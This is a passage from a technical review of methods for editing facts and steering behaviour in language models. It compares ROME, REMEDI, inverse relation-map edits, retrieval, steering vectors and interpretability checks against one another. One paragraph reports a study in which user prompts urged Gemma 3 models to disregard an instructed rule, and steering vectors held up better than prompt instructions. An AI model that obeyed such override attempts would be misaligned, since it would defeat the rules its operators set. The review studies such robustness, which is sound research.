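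ROME produced the text most consistent with the new fact. REMEDI came second, and its efficacy was 18 points higher than prompting's. When the prompt instead named an entity that really had the attribute, GPT-J favored the right object only 79.9% of the time, perhaps because it hadn't learned many of these facts. By this measure, GPT-J favored the right object more reliably for false facts introduced by ROME or REMEDI than for comparable true ones.

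Prompting preserved the most essence, but this may partly reflect its failures, since the description stays as it was when GPT-J ignores the prompted sentence. Essence scores are also hard to interpret because GPT-J chose its words partly at random, so even two descriptions from the unedited model wouldn't match perfectly. Fine-tuning had perfect efficacy, but it changed most predictions about similar entities and made the text repetitive, so no single measure is enough.

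### When the prompt already contains the answer

GPT-J sometimes failed to use information in its prompt. After a sentence about Anita's law office, it wrote that Anita was a nurse. Hernandez, Li and Andreas measured this with 5,000 short biographies. They gave GPT-J one sentence about each person, using only the first name, and compared the probabilities it assigned to 28 occupations. The correct occupation ranked first 55% of the time. When REMEDI also added the sentence's content to GPT-J's hidden state at the person's name, accuracy rose to 71%. With the sentence removed from the prompt, accuracy was 66% with REMEDI and 5% without it.

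The gain from 55% to 71% makes prompting look weaker than it is. REMEDI used no extra information about the person, but it was trained on 5,000 other biographies labelled with occupations, so it could learn which phrases go with which jobs. GPT-J's prompt contained only the sentence, and a fairer comparison would have added some labelled examples to it.

REMEDI's advantage also depended on the model. Llama 2 13B got 71% right from the sentence alone and 72% with REMEDI. When the prompt included the sentence, GPT-2-XL got only about 8% right with or without REMEDI, but it got 27% right with REMEDI when the sentence was left out. On CounterFact, REMEDI clearly beat prompting in both models. Prompting had an efficacy of 84% in each, while REMEDI had 97% in GPT-2-XL and 98% in Llama 2 13B. Overriding a known fact seems to be harder for these models than using information about an unfamiliar person.

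Prompting also had less effect than REMEDI on what follows from a new fact. In another experiment, the researchers gave everyday objects new features, such as being made of metal for an olive. They measured the probability of features that tend to accompany the new one, such as being shiny. Stating the new feature in the prompt raised these probabilities by 0.4 percentage points on average, while REMEDI raised them by 7.1.

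### Why there is no overall ranking

No published study appears to have compared inverted relation maps with ROME or prompting on the same facts. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) is related work that uses relation maps to read family relations from a model. It also measures whether an edit that gives someone a new husband changes the answers to related questions, such as who that man's wife is, but it doesn't use the maps to calculate the edits.

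The published success rates of 81% for inverse edits on GPT-J, 98.2% for REMEDI and 100% for ROME can't be compared directly because they measure different things. An inverse edit had to make the new object the top prediction, while efficacy on CounterFact, like the success rate for attribute directions, only requires the new object to become more likely than the old one.

The facts also differ. The 81% covers only facts that GPT-J knew, at the best settings for each relation. Those edits started from a donor, whereas REMEDI has only a description. Results can vary widely even for a single method. ROME's success rate is 100% on CounterFact but 36% in a newer study with a different model, different facts and a stricter criterion.

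A useful comparison would test every method on the same facts in the same model, score the methods by the same criterion, and choose their settings using separate facts. It should also include ordinary state replacement, so that a failure of the relation map isn't mistaken for a failure of editing at the edited layer.

### Weight editing and prompting on newer models

The newer study, *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested ROME and several of its successors on models including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B. The models wrote answers normally, and another language model judged whether the meaning was right. The study compared weight editing with SCR, which stores new facts as text, retrieves the relevant ones for each question and adds them to the prompt.

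The table gives results for a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. "One edit" means the researchers tested each new fact separately, and "many edits" means they added all the facts in sequence. A "consequence" is a question whose answer follows from the new fact, such as a question about the reverse relation.

| Method | New fact, one edit | New fact, many edits | Consequences, one edit | Consequences, many edits |
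|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| ROME | 36% | 1% | 18% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43% | 46% | 9% | 8% |
| SCR | 85% | 90% | 42% | 45% |

ROME scored low on single edits because the model often produced the right next token after an edit but returned to the old fact as it reasoned further. Scoring only the first token would miss this. Inverse edits and REMEDI also target the next few words, so they might have the same problem in reasoning models, but these experiments tested neither method.

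Repeated editing did more damage. After ten edits with ROME, the model's average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks had fallen by less than three points, but after 100 edits it was almost zero. AlphaEdit, which restricts its updates to directions that have little effect on existing facts, largely preserved the model's reasoning, but the edited model produced fewer than half of the new facts and few of their consequences.

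Ren and colleagues explain the damage by the uneven way hidden states vary. Collect n hidden states from a layer, centre them, and find the singular value σ for each direction. If an edit moves the states by an amount c along a direction, its relative size there is

relative change = c / (σ/√n)

The denominator is how much the states typically vary in that direction. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value is about four million times the smallest. A shift that is negligible relative to the variation in the strongest direction can therefore be very large relative to the variation in the weakest. Small singular values cause a similar problem in the full inverse of a relation map. During sequences of edits, larger relative changes were associated with lower success for ROME (a rank correlation of −0.86), but not significantly for AlphaEdit. The theory assumes that the edits are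 small and the directions stable, but the researchers found that the weak directions drift quickly as edits accumulate. They present the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis.

SCR's strong results suggest that the weakness of prompting seen on GPT-J has shrunk considerably in newer models. Hernandez, Li and Andreas noted that most of their example prompts worked on GPT-4 without editing, although newer models still ignored context in subtler ways. The size of the remaining problem is uncertain because when SCR fails, the model may have ignored the new fact or the system may have retrieved the wrong one. Repeating the CounterFact prompts on current models would measure the weakness directly.

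### AxBench and steering open-ended text

Most recent comparisons between prompting and activation steering concern the content or style of a long answer, not facts about an entity. The main benchmark is *AxBench*, in which Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to make Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers to unrelated requests. It covers 500 concepts at each of four combinations of model and layer. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

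score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any rating scores zero. This scoring penalises a steering vector that inserts the concept but makes the answer worse.

Prompting did best, averaging 0.894. The best steering vector, from ReFT-r1, averaged 0.543. ReFT-r1 learns a single direction for both detecting and adding a concept. Steering with the difference between average states with and without the concept scored 0.239, and steering with sparse autoencoder features scored 0.165. Trained linear classifiers were among the best detectors but scored only 0.098 for steering, which fits the earlier evidence that the best directions for detecting a concept differ from the best ones for controlling it.

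Later work made sparse features more competitive. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selected features by their effect on the output instead of by what activates them, and nearly tripled their score. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabeled the features using topic tags from online forums. With the better labels, both steering and prompting improved. Steering came close to LoRA, a common lightweight fine-tuning method, but remained below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen add that prompting has a built-in advantage because developers trained these models to follow instructions.

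Better training helped more. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, by Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), trains a vector so that the model favours answers with the concept over answers without it, and does the reverse when the vector is removed. On Gemma 3 27B, this vector scored 1.269 and prompting scored 1.547.

A method that imitates prompting has since overtaken it on this benchmark. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared hidden states with and without a steering instruction in the prompt. They found that the instruction changes the states at some tokens a great deal and hardly affects others, whereas most steering methods add the same vector everywhere. Their method learns how strongly to steer each token:

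new state = h + α × max(0, h·w + b) × z

Here h is the current state, z is the steering direction, and α sets the overall strength. The vector w and the number b determine which tokens are steered. In the most successful version, training adjusts z, w and b at every layer so that the hidden states match those the prompt would have produced.

These scores are for the same concepts at layer 20 of each model:

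| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors trained to imitate prompting | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| HyperSteer, a network that generates the intervention from an instruction | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Vector trained on preferences | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference between average states | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

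The method's lead over prompting was small on the larger model and came with less relevant answers on the smaller one. Prompting was better at getting Gemma 2 9B to follow formatting instructions, succeeding 86% of the time, compared with 72% for the best version of the method. Combining a prompt with a steering vector raised the success rate to 93%. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that steering could match or beat prompting for broad goals but fell well behind as the goals became more specific. Prompting worked about equally well at every level of detail in its tests, which covered personality, sentiment and features of language.

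Steering has a clearer advantage when a user tries to undo the instruction. Wu, Yu and colleagues told Gemma 3 models to avoid certain kinds of output, then added user prompts that urged them to disregard this rule. On a scale of 0 to 2, instructions at the start of the prompt scored 0.427 on the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.275 on the 27-billion-parameter model, while steering vectors scored 0.870 and 0.734. The larger model follows instructions more readily, which also made it more likely to follow the user prompts to disregard the rule.

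None of these benchmarks includes inverted relation maps, and a method that scores well at making a model mention a bridge may not be able to change which instrument the model says one musician plays. But the benchmarks do show that whether steering or prompting does better depends heavily on how the researchers obtained the steering vector.

### Choosing a method

For a lasting correction, the first option to consider is to store facts that a system retrieves and adds to the prompt. In tests by Ren and colleagues, this was more reliable than changing the weights, and adding a fact was quick. However, retrieval and longer prompts slow down every answer. Weight editing takes longer for each fact but adds nothing to the running time, so it suits a small number of corrections in a model whose prompts the developer can't control. ROME is a poor choice for a long series of corrections.

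For a temporary change, a sentence in the prompt is usually enough with a current model, and anyone can read and check it. Editing hidden states makes more sense when the model ignores the sentence or a user may try to override it. REMEDI is convenient if there are many attributes to insert and enough examples for training. An inverse edit needs only a handful of examples, but it also requires a donor and a search for the right layer and rank.

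The inverse edit has an advantage over ROME and REMEDI as a test of mechanism, which success rates don't measure. ROME optimises its value vector, and REMEDI its matrix, to produce the desired output, so a successful edit mainly confirms that the optimisation worked. The inverse edit's matrix is computed from derivatives of the unedited model, so a failed edit can be evidence against the estimated map.

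## Whether an edit affects only the intended relation

Suppose an inverse edit works, and GPT-J now completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". Edit success measures only this completion, not whether Davis's birthplace and profession stayed the same, as they should, or whether the family of instruments he plays changed from brass to strings, as it should. CounterFact's neighbourhood score measures effects on other entities, and its essence score compares whole descriptions, so neither shows whether each of these facts is as it should be.

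Suppose an edit makes a model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The model should also change the instrument family it gives for him, because that follows from the new fact. A changed birthplace would be an unwanted side effect, because playing the guitar has no bearing on where someone was born. An edit can succeed at one of these and fail at the other. If it replaces the model's representation of Davis with that of Cat Stevens, the model will get the consequences of playing the guitar right but the birthplace wrong. If it only makes the word "guitar" more likely after "plays the", the birthplace will stay the same, but the model may still say that Davis plays a brass instrument.

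Hernandez and colleagues ran neither test on their edits, so the evidence has to come from related experiments.

### How one edit can reach several relations

The state at "Davis" is the same in "Miles Davis plays the" and "Miles Davis was born in" because attention can't use later words. An edit to that state is therefore the same in both prompts. It changes the predicted birthplace only if later layers use the altered part of the state to predict it.

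Relation maps make this more precise. Let W₁ be the matrix for the edited relation and W₂ the matrix for another relation with the same subject. The inverse edit is Δs = W₁†(o′ − o), where † marks the low-rank inverse. To the extent that the second map is accurate, the edit changes its output in proportion to

W₂Δs = W₂W₁†(o′ − o)

Editing one relation doesn't shift the second relation's output if the two maps respond to perpendicular directions in the subject state. If their matrices are identical, the second output shifts about as much as the first.

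An intermediate case has a state with two coordinates and two maps that each produce a single number, with W₁ = (1, 0) and W₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The smallest edit that raises the first output by 1 is (1, 0), which also raises the second by 0.6. The edit (1, −0.75) raises the first output by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, but it is 25% longer. The inverse of W₁ gives the smaller edit because its formula doesn't include W₂.

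### Maps that work for each other's relations

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, measured how far relation maps are interchangeable. They applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation and recorded

F(j, l) = share of relation l's subjects for which the map for relation j gives the right object

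They compared the outputs with the correct objects, whereas standard faithfulness compares them with the model's own answers.

On the standard dataset of 47 relations, most maps did best on their own relation, but several scored above 70% on another. Christ and colleagues then assembled 79 relations with deliberate overlaps and found blocks of maps that worked on one another's relations. The maps for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic all scored about 65% on one another's relations, and the occupation map scored higher on characteristics than the characteristic map did. The maps for the inside and outside colours of a fruit were also interchangeable, though they were right only about 30% of the time. Other blocks contained relations whose answers are countries or antonyms. The blocks appeared in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

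Christ and colleagues conclude that a map extracts a coarse property, such as a country, rather than a specific relation, such as the country a food comes from. Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. The standard dataset allows only two answers for the gender of an occupation or a characteristic, so a score of 65% isn't far above guessing. In one block of relations, the subject's name already contains the answer, as with theorems named after mathematicians, so a map can handle them all by copying. The blocks also didn't always follow the expected properties. Relations about the gender of named people formed a separate block from those about roles, and the relations about age had nothing in common.

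The study also found that the maps contain a great deal of redundancy. A matrix for GPT-J has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so 47 of them take about 788 million numbers. Christ and colleagues trained a single compact model, a tensor network, to produce all the matrices from embeddings of the relations. In the simpler version, three projections reduce the subject state, the relation's embedding and the object state to a, b and c dimensions, and a small core combines the results. The number of parameters is

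4,096 × (a + b + c) + abc

With a = c = 50 and b = 8, that is about 460,000. Networks with fewer than a million parameters had higher average faithfulness than the derivative method, which scored 41%.

That comparison favours the networks, because the derivative method uses only eight examples per relation. On unseen facts from the larger collection, the networks averaged 42%, compared with 30% for always giving a relation's most common answer. Shared properties also can't fully explain the compression, since it worked on the original 47 relations, most of which overlap little. When Christ and colleagues held out whole relations, the network produced good maps only for those with a near-equivalent in the training set. Arithmetic was an exception, as a network trained on relations such as "plus 6" averaged 96% on additions and subtractions that weren't in its training set.

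All of these tests are about reading facts out, so they are only indirect evidence about edits. Many of the interchangeable maps apply to different kinds of subject. For example, editing the gender associated with a nurse can't disturb the gender associated with a nursing degree, because the two have separate subject states. An edit could disturb another relation if the two share subjects, but testing one relation's map on the other may understate their overlap. The maps for a country's capital and its currency could both depend on the same information about the country's identity, yet score zero on each other's relation because one outputs cities and the other outputs currencies.

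The hybrid maps of Rohweder and colleagues are more informative here because they keep one relation's shared part and replace only the part that depends on the subject. Besides the countries described earlier, the researchers tested 24 athletes in OLMo-3-7B. The map for an athlete's position was right for 19 athletes, and for 21 when it used the sport map's subject-dependent part. The reverse exchange lowered the sport map's score only from 22 to 21. The shared parts alone gave the right position for just seven athletes and the right sport for six.

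If the matrices for an athlete's sport and position have nearly the same effect, an inverse edit to the sport should also change the position. That would be useful here, because a goalkeeper who becomes a basketball player needs a new position, but similar matrices would cause the same side effect between two relations that ought to be independent.

### What the subject state carries before the question

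Rohweder and colleagues explain such exchanges by arguing that linear decodability depends largely on what the subject state already carries, and less on the relation. Their evidence is the readout described earlier, which ignores the relation. They call it the entity lens, and define it for an entity e as

lens(e) = average of Jᵢ(sₑ − sᵢ)

Here sₑ is the entity's state, the sᵢ are the states of other entities of the same type, and each Jᵢ is a Jacobian for the prompt "is known for". Subtracting sᵢ leaves what distinguishes the entity from those other entities.

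The lens output depends on the choice of peers. For a group of French speakers, the word "French" had a median rank of 47 when the comparison set contained no French people, but fell to 665 when it contained eight. A second version of the lens avoids this problem by skipping the subtraction.

The correlation between the lens's rankings and faithfulness (0.74 across 28 relations) doesn't seem to come from an obvious confounder. It rose to 0.78 after controlling for the number of subjects per object and the frequency of the answer tokens, and it stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when any one type of subject was left out. For athletes, the second version of the lens could even replace the subject-dependent part of a map, giving the right sport for 21 and the right position for 18. The replacement worked less well for countries, giving seven correct capitals compared with 12 for the unmodified map.

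The result is less stable in other models. Across six of them, the correlation ranged from 0.43 in GPT-J to 0.69 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3 8B, it ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 depending on the wording of the neutral prompt. Decoding the subject state directly, without derivatives, predicted faithfulness better in that model (0.79). This still supports the importance of the subject state, but it gives little reason to prefer this lens. The lens also poorly predicted which individual facts within a relation a map would get right, with a median correlation of 0.24.

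Even if the state at "Davis" already holds many facts about him, those facts could lie along separate directions, and a careful edit would then change only one of them.

### Testing separability directly

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built a benchmark to find out whether attributes are separable in this sense. In one example, the researcher runs the model on "Tokyo is a large city", saves the state at "Tokyo", and inserts part of it at "Paris" in another prompt:

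new state = s + RᵀR(s′ − s)

Here s is the state for Paris and s′ the state for Tokyo. The rows of R are k perpendicular unit vectors, so the formula changes the state only along those k directions. The aim is to find directions that carry one attribute, such as the continent, and nothing else. The benchmark has two scores:

- Cause is the share of questions about the target attribute for which the model gives the donor's answer ("Asia").
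- Iso is the share of questions about other attributes for which the model keeps the original answer ("French").

The overall score is their average. An ideal inverse edit has the same form, with the relation map's strongest input directions as the rows of R, so the benchmark addresses the same problem even though it doesn't include relation maps.

Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. On entities not used in training, replacing the whole state scored 40.5% on average, sparse autoencoder features 48.6%, and the best method 60.1%. An unedited model would score about 50%, because almost every answer would stay the same, including the one that should change.

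Results for individual attributes are more revealing, and the table compares them for two ways of finding R for cities. Distributed alignment search trains R only to change the target attribute. Its multi-task version, the best method overall, also trains R to preserve the other attributes.

| Target attribute | Target changed, basic search | Others preserved, basic search | Target changed, multi-task | Others preserved, multi-task |
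|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 84% | 30% | 66% | 83% |
| Continent | 86% | 67% | 69% | 92% |
| Language | 74% | 36% | 52% | 86% |
| Time zone | 74% | 71% | 62% | 93% |
| Latitude | 63% | 53% | 48% | 91% |
| Longitude | 57% | 50% | 46% | 93% |

One edit changed the country 84% of the time, which would look good by the usual measure, but it also altered most of the other answers. Hernandez and colleagues likewise chose the layer and rank of their inverse edits based only on success on the target relation. Rank may matter because in RAVEL, using more directions generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score.

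Training for preservation made the edits affect other attributes much less, but the edits then failed more often. Some of that loss may be unavoidable. All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude, but language and continent could be changed independently.

Verbs are the clearest case of a swap. The basic search changed the past tense of unseen verbs 92% of the time but preserved only 12% of the answers about definition, pronunciation and third-person form. The multi-task version preserved 88% of those answers but changed the past tense only about 1% of the time. The edited state seems to identify the verb, and later layers seem to derive the past tense from it. This would also explain why an inverse edit to the past tense of "close" produced "walked".

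How well an edit isolates one attribute also depends on the layer. For the country of a city, the multi-task version's Iso score in Llama 2 rose from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16, halfway through the model. In GPT-J, the best inverse edits to countries were at layers 1 to 3, where an edit may amount to swapping the entity. If GPT-J resembles Llama 2 in this respect, inverse edits succeed most often at the layers where changing one attribute alone is hardest.

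*HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) later improved on these scores by training a second transformer, which takes a description such as "the country of a city" and selects the tokens to edit and the directions to change. The method achieved the best results on RAVEL at the time, using 128 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3 8B. Sun and colleagues warn that a method this powerful might add information to the model instead of finding what is already there, so they limited its design. *MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark that includes RAVEL's questions about country, continent and language, also reports that these attributes are generally separable.

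Progress with sparse autoencoders has been slower. *SAEBench* (2025) adapted RAVEL to them by learning which features to transfer from one city to another. *C2R* (2026) introduced a training constraint that reduced two common defects in such features but barely changed the RAVEL score.

An average score also doesn't show which edits are clean. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) link two inputs if exchanging part of their states has the expected effect in both directions, then look for groups in which nearly all pairs are linked. They demonstrated the method on a small GPT-2 model that they had trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C". For one set of directions, 78% of exchanges worked, but mostly for inputs where "A and B" was false, so that C alone determined the answer. The average alone had made these directions seem to carry the final answer. An Iso score of 83%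 could likewise combine clean edits for some cities with poor ones for others.

### Spillover from weight edits

Researchers have measured the same problem in weight edits, using the kind of facts that people want to edit. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relation Also Knows*, give the example of the footballer Marco Reus. After ROME changes his citizenship from Germany to Britain, the model also gives answers related to Britain when asked about unrelated facts, such as who his wife is.

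To measure this, they added unrelated facts about each edited subject to CounterFact. The model passes if it gives the original answer a higher probability than the inserted object. After ROME edits, GPT-2-XL passed only 41% of the time, GPT-J 49% and Llama 2 7B 54%. The test is lenient because it misses cases where the answer changes to something other than the inserted object. For example, a model that moved Reus to an English club but still ranked his real club above "Britain" would pass.

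Liu and colleagues blame the position of the edit. ROME acts at the last token of the subject's name, before the model has processed the words that specify the relation. They propose RETS, which edits a later layer's response to the last token of the relation. By then the state also contains information about the subject, and RETS adds a constraint to protect other subjects. The results for GPT-J show what this gains and costs:

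| Method | New fact | New fact, reworded | Same relation, other subjects | Same subject, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.0% | 79.4% | 48.5% |
| RETS | 100% | 74.2% | 65.5% | 83.3% |
| RETS without the constraint | 100% | 82.0% | 23.7% | 90.7% |

Moving the edit to the relation mostly replaces one side effect with another. On its own, an edit that makes Reus British would tend to make other people British too, so RETS adds a constraint on the subject. With this constraint, RETS protects the subject's other facts much better than ROME does, but it does worse on other subjects and on reworded questions, and its text is less fluent.

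Inverse edits act at the same token as ROME, so ROME's results are a reason to expect spillover from them, but not a basis for predicting how much. ROME's optimised value may promote the new object in response to many questions, whereas an inverse edit is designed to change the subject state in a way that changes the output of one relation's map.

### Facts that should change

Preserving everything else can be the wrong goal. For an edit that moves Paris to Japan, *SAEBench* describes the ideal result as a model that places Paris in Japan but still has its people speaking French, which is odd but coherent. But RAVEL also requires the continent to remain Europe and the latitude, longitude and time zone to stay the same, so a model that moved Paris consistently would lose points on all four. Although the Iso score is a good measure of whether attributes are separable inside a model, it is therefore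 a poor measure of whether an edit leaves the model with sensible beliefs.

Huang and colleagues distinguish their benchmark from RippleEdits, a 2024 benchmark by Cohen and colleagues, because RippleEdits considers which attributes entail others. By that standard, an edited model should place Paris in Asia. The same answer can therefore be right under one benchmark and wrong under the other, so a researcher has to decide in advance which facts depend on the edited one. MQuAKE, a benchmark related to RippleEdits, uses questions that require several steps, such as naming the continent of the country in which a city lies.

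In ordinary language models, it is hard to make an edit to one fact also change the facts that follow from it. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, a single ROME edit produced the consequences of a new fact only half as often as the fact itself. A likely obstacle is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is the parent of B" often can't infer that B is the child of A. If the model doesn't connect the two facts, we shouldn't expect editing one to change the other.

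In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim and colleagues tested whether this is a limitation of transformers or a result of how they learn. They invented 1,000 families of ten people, connected by eight relations such as husband, mother and son. The training text included every relation for half the families, but for the other half it left out every statement of who someone's father or mother was, which a model could infer from the remaining facts.

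They trained 27 models with 206 million parameters each, varying only the random seed and the weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. All the models learned the training facts perfectly. Those with little weight decay failed to infer the missing parents. Some models with more weight decay also failed, but others were almost always right.

The successful models had a bilinear structure in their middle layers. For each relation r, Kim and colleagues fitted a matrix Mᵣ to produce a score for any two people, using the hidden states s and o at their names:

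score = sᵀMᵣo

The score sᵀMo should be 1 if the relation represented by M holds between s and o, and 0 otherwise. Transposing M should reverse the relation, because sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs. If M represents "husband", its transpose should represent "wife". Multiplying matrices should combine relations, so the matrices for "mother" and "husband" should give "father". Both operations worked well in the successful model examined closely, and poorly in an unsuccessful one. In the successful model, the bilinear scores identified the right relative more than 95% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing within the family.

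Ordinary relation maps, estimated from derivatives, performed near or below that guessing level in the same model. So a model can have a consistent relational structure that a relation map misses.

Kim and colleagues then changed who a woman's husband was by fine-tuning the output matrix of one feedforward layer. They made 50 such edits per model and repeated them at each of the 12 layers. In every model, nearly all the edits changed the intended fact. In the successful models, the edits also updated the new husband's wife and the children's father to match. In the others, these changes almost never followed. The successful models also better preserved facts that should have stayed the same, such as who someone's brother was, so their consistency didn't bring more side effects.

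Across models, the accuracy of the bilinear scores accounted for 94% of the variation in how well edits spread to related facts. The best layers to edit were 1 to 4, which come before the layers where the structure was clearest (6 to 9). Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit works best where the model is still forming the structure, so that later layers can build the new fact into it.

Training a model from scratch gives researchers control that they lack with a large model. They know every fact the model has seen, so if it correctly answers who someone's father is when that fact was left out of training, it must have inferred the answer. They can also compare models trained on identical text. The experiment shows that a transformer can store relations in a way that lets one edit update several facts, and that ordinary training doesn't guarantee this. It is weaker evidence that the bilinear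 structure causes the consistency. Stronger weight decay could have produced both, and the researchers didn't remove the structure from a successful model to test whether edits would still update related facts.

It is unclear how far this applies to large models. The families form a closed world of eight relations with exact rules, and every fact appears in the same short form. Knowledge about musicians has few such rules, and text about them is uneven and sometimes wrong. Kim and colleagues haven't checked whether large pretrained models contain this structure, and they doubt that any single geometry covers all of a model's knowledge. They also edited weights, so we don't know whether changing one hidden state would change the children's father, even in their small models.

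## What a successful edit shows about the model's own computation

Hernandez and colleagues used inverse edits to test their maps, and failures would have counted against the maps. But successful edits don't prove that a map describes the model's own computation, because an edit can work for other reasons. For example, an inverse edit makes GPT-J answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, but the unedited model may not get "trumpet" by reading the same directions of the subject state.

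An edit tests sufficiency, meaning that changing the state along the map's directions is enough to change the answer. Natural use and necessity are separate claims. Natural use means that in ordinary runs those directions carry information about the instrument and the later layers take the answer from it. Necessity means that GPT-J couldn't produce "trumpet" without those directions. A model can use a structure without needing it, and an edit can change the answer even if the edited direction carries no information in ordinary runs.

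### An edit through an unused path

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that has one input x, three hidden units and one output:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x

The network copies its input x to its output through the third unit. The first unit also holds x but has no effect on the output. The second unit would affect the output, but it is always zero.

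Suppose the input is 1 and we want the output that belongs to an input of 5. Copying the third unit from a run on 5 gives the hidden state (1, 0, 5) and the output 5, as expected. But we could also copy along the direction halfway between the other two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by 4/√2 along v, so the edit is

change = (4/√2) × v = (2, 2, 0)

edited state = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

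output = 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The output is again 5, although the third unit hasn't changed. The edit took the difference between the two inputs from the first unit and transferred it to the second, which is inactive in every normal run. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. v looks like the direction that carries the input if we check only the output, and a search for directions that change the output could return v as easily as the third unit.

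### Name positions in GPT-2

Feedforward layers can contain many such directions. In GPT-2 Small, each layer expands the hidden state into 3,072 activations and then compresses them into an update of 768 numbers. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activations therefore have no effect on the update, however much they vary from prompt to prompt. The part of a direction that lies in those dimensions is disconnected from the output, like the first unit in the small network.

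Makelov and colleagues tested this on prompts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this signal to pick the other name. The feedforward part of layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little.

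The researchers used distributed alignment search to find one direction in that layer's activations and another in the hidden state after the layer. They copied each direction from a prompt with the two names in the opposite order and measured how far the model's preference for the right name fell. A fall of more than 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers copied | In the feedforward activations | In the hidden state |
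|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

The feedforward direction lost most of its effect when the researchers removed the part that can't influence the output. Copying all the activations slightly strengthened the right answer, which is hard to explain if the layer normally carries the position signal. When the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers, the search found a direction with a still larger effect, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the layer had learned.

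The direction in the hidden state passed the same checks. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the later heads' attention between the two names, which the researchers had calculated separately from gradients. They recommend searching in hidden states because every update at a token is added there, so no earlier component can bypass the edit at that position. However, one of the checks is less exact for hidden states. Every direction affected at least one later component, so the researchers counted a direction as disconnected if it did not affect any of three particular attention heads.

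### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction fail the test. They apply the test to the third unit of the small network, which does carry the input. Part of that direction also has no effect on the output, because a fall in the second unit can offset a rise in the third. Removing this part changes (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2), and copying along the new direction moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect. They explain that the states a network produces needn't align with the directions that affect its next step, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part.

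They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The feedforward direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, whereas they routinely see much higher rates in their own work, such as 85%. Makelov and colleagues had defended their graded measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that halves the model's preference would matter even if it never changes the answer alone. They also concede that rotating the small network's coordinates would make v look genuine and the third unit look suspect. Calling one of them illusory assumes that units or layers are the right parts to use in explaining a model.

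The objection is a good reason not to rely only on the test of removing the disconnected part. It does less to explain the other two findings, that copying the whole layer didn't work and that random weights did. The layer might contain two position signals that normally cancel out, and the edit might change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because they expect to find such a direction in every feedforward layer between two components that communicate, and it would be odd for all those layers to contain cancelling signals.

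### Single directions and rank-one weight edits

Makelov and colleagues saw the same thing with facts. They searched a feedforward layer for single directions that would make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome when copied from a prompt about the Colosseum. They found such directions, but the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and copying all of the layer's activations had a negligible effect.

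These edits are closely related to ROME, the weight-editing method described earlier. ROME changes a layer's second matrix from M to M + abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. If x stands for the activations that M multiplies, the layer's output changes by

(bᵀx) a

Now leave the weights alone and edit the activations along one direction u, which can have any length:

new activations = x − (uᵀx) u

The layer's output then changes by

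−(uᵀx) Mu

This is exactly what a rank-one weight edit with a = Mu and b = −u would add. In the other direction, a given ROME edit can be imitated only approximately, and Mu has to point along a while u stays close to −b. This is possible because the disconnected part of u can be adjusted to match b without affecting Mu.

Makelov and colleagues calculated such imitations for ROME edits of CounterFact facts in GPT-2-XL and found a close match in layers 20 to 35. They measured success by the rewrite score, which is the increase in the new object's probability divided by the largest possible increase. When they removed the disconnected part of u, every score fell below 0.001. They also turned their single-direction edits of facts into permanent weight edits, which gave nearly the same predictions.

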